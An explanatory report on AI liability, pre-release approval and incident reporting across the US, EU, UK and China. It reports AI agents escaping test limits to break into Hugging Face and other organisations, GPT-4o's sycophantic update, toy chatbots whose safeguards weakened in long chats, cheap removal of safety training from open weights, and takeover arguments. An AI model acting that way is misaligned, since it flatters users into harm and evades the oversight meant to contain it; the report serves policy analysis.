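The buyer doesn't expect to inherit the claims. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of them, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract signed in November requires a court order clearing the buyer of liability for any conversations before the sale closes. A family whose child was harmed in 2025 could therefore find the same app still running under the same name, with a new owner who isn't liable for the harm.

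Such families may still be able to sue other defendants. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character Technologies' model and rehired its founders. Since a Supreme Court decision that same year, a bankruptcy plan generally can't cancel claims against third parties without the claimants' consent. The Florida court's ruling on Google may therefore help future plaintiffs more than its ruling on products.

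The sale also puts the safety improvements at risk, whereas a safety standard would bind any owner of the app. After the lawsuits began, Character.AI added pop-ups with mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. Rijo reports that the contract doesn't commit the buyer to any safety rules after closing, though the buyer has publicly promised to keep up safety standards, and that the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. State attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must deal with child safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

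### The European Union calls software a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive mostly settles the question that the Florida court faced. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software, whether downloaded or used over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, and whether the product can keep learning after sale.

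The old 1985 directive let a maker escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the maker still controls the software. A company is liable for a defect its update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. This rule would cover an update like OpenAI's sycophantic one of April 2025 if it injured someone.

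The directive also helps with proof. If the man with epilepsy sued in France, he could use these rules:

- **Disclosure:** once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- **Broken safety rules:** the court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
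- **Obvious malfunction:** the same applies if the product plainly malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- **Excessive difficulty:** if technical complexity makes proof too hard, he needs to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption with evidence. In most member states, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though this defence would apply to few of the documented AI harms.

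The second rule ties liability to safety standards, but there are few mandatory ones for AI yet. The most obvious are the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements don't apply yet and won't cover most general chatbots.

The directive also leaves unclear whether it covers harmful advice, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours. The writer had meant minutes. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, since the advice was a service separate from the paper. A chatbot's developer could argue that a bad dosing schedule is information too. A court will have to decide, but the better view is that the directive covers the schedule, because it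 came from a fault in software that the developer designed and sold, whereas the physical newspaper had no fault.

### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive lets people claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination, so a woman rejected by a biased hiring program can't use it. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into can't use it either.

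A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. It kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

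Several members of the European Parliament now want something like it back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, who named Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak among those who see gaps in the law. The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act is enough to deal with such risks. The critics are right that it leaves a gap, because fines under the Act don't compensate victims. Product liability may not help them either, since it requires that a product has gone on the market, and a model that a company is still testing may never have done so.

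### Tangible items in Britain

Britain left the EU before these changes, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is still based on the 1985 directive. The Act makes producers strictly liable for defective goods. Software inside a car or a toy bear counts as part of the goods, but a chatbot on a website probably doesn't count as goods. In England, the man with epilepsy would most likely have to sue for negligence and prove fault without the European presumptions.

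The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers broad powers to set safety requirements for products, but it defines a product as "a tangible item". Ministers can therefore use it to regulate the software in a physical product, but not a chatbot that people reach through a browser. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, but it treats them as online services and focuses on illegal content and content harmful to children, so it would do little about a chatbot that gives a wrong dose.

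The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, took up product liability in 2025 and is examining whether the 1987 Act suits software and AI. Adding software to that Act's definition of a product would be simple, but reformers also have to decide whether an update restarts the ten-year limit on claims and how much to help claimants prove their case. One advantage of copying the European rules is that companies selling in both markets must already follow them. But this would leave the 2025 Act's definition unchanged, so someone harmed by a dangerous chatbot could claim compensation even though product inspectors had no power to withdraw it.

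### Talking toys

British inspectors can stop the sale of a toy bear with a chatbot inside because the bear is a tangible item, but they can't do the same for an app that lets a child talk to the same model on a parent's phone.

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. The worst was Kumma, a bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find matches and knives, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on, so a quick check in a shop would have missed much of this. OpenAI cut off Kumma's maker, FoloToy, before any regulator acted. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, reviewed it internally, and put it back on sale within weeks.

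In November 2026, 52 British MPs and peers demanded a ban on AI toys. The ban would replace self-declaration with something close to approval, but nobody has said what counts as proof of safety. If a laboratory held 3,000 varied conversations with a toy and none went wrong, the failure rate would probably be below one in 1,000 conversations, by the rule of three. A child who talks to the toy once a day could still have about a 31% chance of at least one bad conversation in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). Lowering that figure to about 1% would take 100,000 conversations without a failure, which a laboratory could manage only by having another program play the child.

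Even so, a temporary ban is easier to justify for toys than for most AI products, because children lose little by waiting a year or two for a talking toy. A child could still use the same model on a tablet, so the ban would mainly protect the youngest children, who have toys but no tablets of their own.

### Can lawsuits lead to better standards?

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that lawsuits give regulators information they need to write better standards, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. Regulators who write detailed rules before a technology goes on sale have to guess at its risks. Lawsuits begin with harms that have happened and force companies to reveal what they knew, which she calls an "information-forcing" function. She would also let people sue over an approved device if their case raised a risk that the regulator had not considered.

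After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, for example, an engineer working for her parents' lawyer took apart the ignition switches of several cars. He found that General Motors had changed the switch without changing its part number, which hid the defect from anyone comparing old cars with new ones. The company started a recall in 2014 that grew to 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the fault. The federal safety agency had twice looked at the cars and decided not to investigate.

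Chatbot cases have already exposed one important failure mode. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Without waiting for a verdict, a standard could require developers to test a model's answers after several hundred messages as well as after one. Less than three months later, PIRG found the same weakness in toys. The problem was already public, but no standard required toy makers to test for it.

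Sharkey's mechanism is also slow. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother's case ended almost two years later without a finding about the app. By then Character.AI had changed its models and its rules for teenagers. The recall saved lives because cars from 2010 were still on the road in 2014, but a verdict on a chatbot may apply to a model that its developer retired years earlier. Lessons about age checks or long conversations will stay useful longer than lessons about one model's answers.

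Settlements keep much of the evidence private, so a company can pay several families in turn without making its internal documents public. Families have good reasons to settle, since a trial is expensive and painful and they might lose. The lawsuits over the Therac-25 also ended in settlements.

Causation is even harder to prove. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If they died by suicide at about the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 5%, 3,600 more would die, but the chance that the chatbot had made the difference in any one case would average less than 5%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. Chat logs can make an individual case much stronger than the average, as they did for the Raines, but they can't show whether suicides rose slightly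 or fell across a whole population. Finding that out requires the kind of comparison that eventually revealed the harm from Vioxx.

A simple reporting rule would remedy some of these weaknesses. Since the early 2000s, American carmakers have had to tell the safety agency about claims that blame a defect for a death or injury, including claims they later settle. If chatbot developers had the same duty, a regulator could see that six families in six states were describing the same failure, even if none of their cases went to trial. But someone would have to read the reports carefully. The agency had received such reports about General Motors' cars for years before the Meltons' engineer opened up the switches and found the defect.

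## Can the most capable models be checked before release and withdrawn afterwards?

Reports of injuries help only if somebody can then check the product again or take it off the market. As of December 2026, a company can release a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the European Union without any authority's approval, and developers do most of the testing, reporting and withdrawing themselves. For example, OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April 2025 and withdrew it in less than a week.

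### One bad update, from release to repair

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, without first testing it for flattery. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Those users found the fault, and over the weekend they posted screenshots in which the model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone for giving up their medication. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

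This worked extremely well as a recall, because OpenAI repaired every copy within five days and customers didn't have to do anything. But the surveillance was poor. Complaints on social media can expose a fault that looks ridiculous in a screenshot, but they could easily miss a model that flatters people more subtly, or only late in long private conversations. Nobody counted the people who had acted on the bad advice, either.

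OpenAI then added a test for sycophancy and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to the standard tests for later models.

Extreme sycophancy does not seem to have come back, but milder versions persisted. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. So many users missed GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying customers within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also rated the flattering answers as better. Unlike a dangerous fault in a boiler, sycophancy appeals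 to many users, so competition pushes developers back towards it.

### Should an authority approve each model?

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency for algorithms modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. It would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, and set performance standards. Most would face light rules, such as disclosure requirements. The agency would require pre-market approval only for the most dangerous and least predictable algorithms, and could approve an algorithm for one use while forbidding others. Tutt doubted that lawsuits would be enough, because victims would struggle to prove what had gone wrong and who was responsible.

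The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adapted the idea to general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed checkpoints throughout a model's life, and the developer would have to prove safety at each one. The regulator would examine the evidence directly, and industry fees would pay for the work. Brad Smith's proposal for sign-off by government evaluators is similar.

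Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they describe approval regulation as a licence that depends on experiments the maker has to run, and they find four ways in which frontier AI fits it badly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill is the same pill in every pharmacy, but a model changes with each update, and other companies build it into their own products.
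- **Nobody knows the odds.** Drug trials measure the frequency of harms that doctors can describe. Some of the harms people fear from AI have never happened.
- **Harm can spread.** A bad drug mostly injures the patients who take it, whereas a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers injures people who never used it.
- **Responsibility is scattered.** As with the talking toys, several companies may share it.

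Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They suggest that governments first learn from lighter rules and from better tests.

Rough arithmetic shows how much the second problem matters. Suppose a model would bring its users $2 billion of benefits a year, so that a three-month review costs them $500 million, and that the review would catch any danger of a $100 billion disaster. The review breaks even if the chance of that disaster is 1 in 200. At 1 in 1,000 it would prevent an expected loss of only $100 million, while at 1 in 100 it would prevent $1 billion. No existing test can reliably show which side of the break-even point a new model is on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposal by OpenAI, complained that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the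 proposal, a federal agency would develop the methods later, together with the firms it would be evaluating.

Slow review is another difficulty. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and an AI developer may replace its model twice in that time. A regulator could borrow the FDA's change control plans, but such a plan would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if the approved tests had covered sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules already prohibited sycophancy, so an official who required a test for each rule would have caught the problem.

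China comes closest to pre-market approval. Companies there must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launch and test it according to a national standard. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Much of the standard concerns politics and censorship, so few democracies would want to copy it, but it shows that a numerical standard for chatbots can be written. However, a chatbot can pass even if 10% of its answers are unacceptable, so passing is far from ruling out disasters.

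In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a 30-day review, but Digital Applied (2026) describes it as voluntary.

Approval at the point of sale would also come too late for some dangers, because an AI system, unlike a new drug, can reach outside the laboratory on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. A rule that applies only once a company sells a model would not have covered that test. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of the House of Commons science committee mentioned the incident and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

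### Anthropic's draft law

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for American regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that governments could also block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

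On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was noticeably weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

- **Blocking a model:** the government could do this only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
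- **Procedure:** the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model.
- **Evaluators:** they would register with the department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result.
- **State laws:** the federal law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

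Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had much the same incentive, because the boat's owner paid their fee.

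The court procedure also drew criticism. Judges would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures, and AI that automates AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the draft was not clearly better than no law at all, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic told lawmakers within days that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

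The company had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department had required it to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A developer with that experience has grounds to fear arbitrary orders as well as dangerous models. But a law could address that concern by letting officials suspend a model for, say, two weeks without first winning in court, and requiring them to convince a judge before extending the order.

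The burden of proof matters more than the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. A drug stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, whereas under Anthropic's draft a model would stay on the market until the government had shown that it was dangerous. Evidence about frontier models is usually weak, and under the draft weak evidence would count in favour of release, not against it as it does for drugs.

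### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in the industry to the file that a drug company submits. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a chain of claims about misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is much like the safety case that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars.

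In October, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to their safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

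An agency applying the FDA's rule would probably have asked for more evidence before allowing those models onto the market, because the developer had not shown that they were safe. But a Commerce Department lawyer working under Anthropic's draft would have had no case, because the outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low.

The terms of that review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. Still, readers had to trust that Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review to be published.

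Newer arrangements give evaluators more access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

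Access to internal data affects what evaluators can conclude. METR's evaluators read the private version of Anthropic's August report and many other internal data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the factor was to two.

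Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. METR is allowed to say whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. This is a partial safeguard, because it helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but METR has less power. Bank examiners can legally demand documents, and their agency can restrict a bank that ignores them. METR's staff depend on an invitation, and their main power is to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody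 yet knows how to do such an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want an official body to audit the auditors. They warn that a finding about an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks.

The EU expects outside evaluation more generally. Under its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable ones should send the Commission a report on each model's risks, normally before release, and use independent evaluators. There are exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator or the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way to satisfy the AI Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

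Like EN 18286, the code mostly regulates how a company works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments. A developer must decide who owns, oversees and monitors each risk and who provides assurance, and must give these people enough staff and computing power. This is worth requiring, because Boeing's chief engineer approved a redesign without knowing the facts that made it dangerous. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

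### Britain's ten gaps

Britain has arguably the best government testing body and almost no law to go with it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will tell it about incidents or act when its assessment differs from their own. Most of the ten gaps that the committee lists have at least a partial answer in California or the EU:

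| Gap in Britain | Closest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Acceptable harms and risks undefined | California defines a catastrophe, but not an acceptable chance of one |
| No legal power to obtain models | The European Commission can demand access |
| No independent verification | EU code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | California requires summaries of the risks from internal use |
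| No safety evidence before release | EU code expects a report on each model |
| No mandatory incident reports | California and the EU; New York from 2027 |
| No power to stop a model | The Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | No close equivalent |
| Poor liability and redress | EU Product Liability Directive |
| Poor protection for whistleblowers | California protects staff who report catastrophic risks |

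The committee doesn't think filling the gaps one by one would be enough, so it also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would cover dangers nobody has listed. It says that decisions about which risks society accepts belong to a government accountable to Parliament. The people writing Europe's AI standards have so far avoided this principle. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, but both committees can only make recommendations.

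### Who has to report an incident?

Reporting is the stage where the law has moved furthest.

| Place | In force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious security breaches, ten for deaths, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights or property.

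The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's law covers the theft or alteration of a model, or loss of control over one, if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The GPT-4o update would not have counted, even though it reached hundreds of millions of people. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have counted either, because nobody was physically hurt and it happened during a test. Like the crash reports for driverless cars, these rules mostly cover events that cause injury and leave out the near misses that come before them.

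A deadline also doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, while assembling records to share with METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million more records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic was conscientious, and the outside review plainly helped. But a 15-day deadline that starts on discovery would have allowed the January incident to go unreported for seven months, so a reporting law should also require developers to keep such records and search them regularly.

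*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It considers whether a regulator should receive the reports. American pilots report near misses to NASA, which can't punish them, and those who promptly report an accidental violation usually avoid a penalty. AI companies could have a similar confidential channel for near misses, alongside compulsory reports of actual harm.

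*A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) would link the reports to evidence from before release. A developer would first write a "national security case" arguing that its model was safe to deploy, and the government would define incidents in relation to that case. A report could then reveal a mistake in the argument before the mistake killed anyone. The MAX's 10-second simulator test was evidence of this kind, but nobody was required to report it.

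### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run the model. They then can't roll it back as OpenAI did, because they can't switch off other people's copies or force an update. They also don't know who has copies, whereas a carmaker has a register of owners it can write to. They can release a better version, but people who prefer the faulty one will keep it.

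Users can also remove the safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 to undo most of the safety training of Llama 2, which Meta had released with open weights. A test of what the original model refuses therefore gives little information about the versions that may be circulating a month later.

The best check is to attack the model in this way before publishing it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model GPT-OSS in August 2025, its researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They concluded that even those versions fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is a sensible standard for an irreversible release because it tests what a determined user could turn the model into, not just the model as shipped. But the result holds only for the training methods of the time, and those methods will keep improving after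 the weights are released.

Authorities can still ask hosting sites to remove a model and forbid companies to build products on it, which would keep it away from most ordinary customers. This won't stop a criminal with a saved copy, and withdrawing a model is even harder when the developer is abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of their models with open weights, and that most leading developers are in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

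These problems don't justify banning open weights. Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than one they can only use through a company's website, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to anyone, and no company can withdraw it from people who depend on it. Most open models are also weaker than the best closed ones, so their dangers are usually ones society has already faced. The case for a stricter test before release is strongest when an open model would be the first model, open or closed, to have a dangerous ability.

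### When the first failure could be the last

The rules for boilers, drugs and cars all followed failures that left plenty of people alive to write them. Some researchers think that AI will not allow this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

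1. Developers may build an AI system capable enough to overpower humanity.
2. They train models without being able to specify or check what aims the models end up with.
3. Tests on weaker systems can't settle how a much stronger one will behave, because only the stronger one will have a real chance to take over.
4. So the first serious test is the one that counts, and nobody can revise the rules after failing it.

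They conclude that governments should stop the development of such systems by international agreement. One can accept the structure of the argument while being much less sure than they are of its first and third steps. If there is even a modest chance that the argument is right, a regime that waits for accidents is inadequate for this danger, however well it works for talking toys, because even perfect incident reports would not help if the first came too late.

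The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They therefore expect many small failures before any very large one, and enough time for ordinary regulation, audits and liability to work.

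Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies could make matters worse, because it would concentrate power and one compromised company could endanger everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. For example, defenders would use AI to find and repair software flaws before hackers exploit them, and governments would strengthen disease surveillance and control access to the materials needed to make dangerous pathogens. These measures work even if the attacker uses an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

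That last point is persuasive. Once weights are public, most of the remaining options are defensive, and better hospital security would be worth having even if no AI ever attacked a hospital. The argument from slow adoption is less convincing. It applies to a hospital deciding whether to trust a diagnostic program, but not to criminals or to a model's developer, who is usually its first user, because neither has to wait for institutional approval. The agents in the 2026 break-ins were still being tested, and they had either been given outside access by accident or obtained it themselves. In those cases, people's decisions about what to connect limited the systems' power less than Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction requires.

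The dispute matters a great deal for the few models that might be the first to have some catastrophic ability. A regulator that waits for proof of imminent danger from those models is relying on Narayanan and Kapoor being right. The dispute makes little difference to how governments should treat a flattering chatbot or a biased hiring program, because failures there are frequent and survivable.

Their view can at least be checked against events, because it predicts that small failures will come first and that institutions will respond to them in time. The break-ins of 2026 were small failures, but four months after the one at Hugging Face, the Commons committee found that Britain still had no law requiring companies to report such break-ins.
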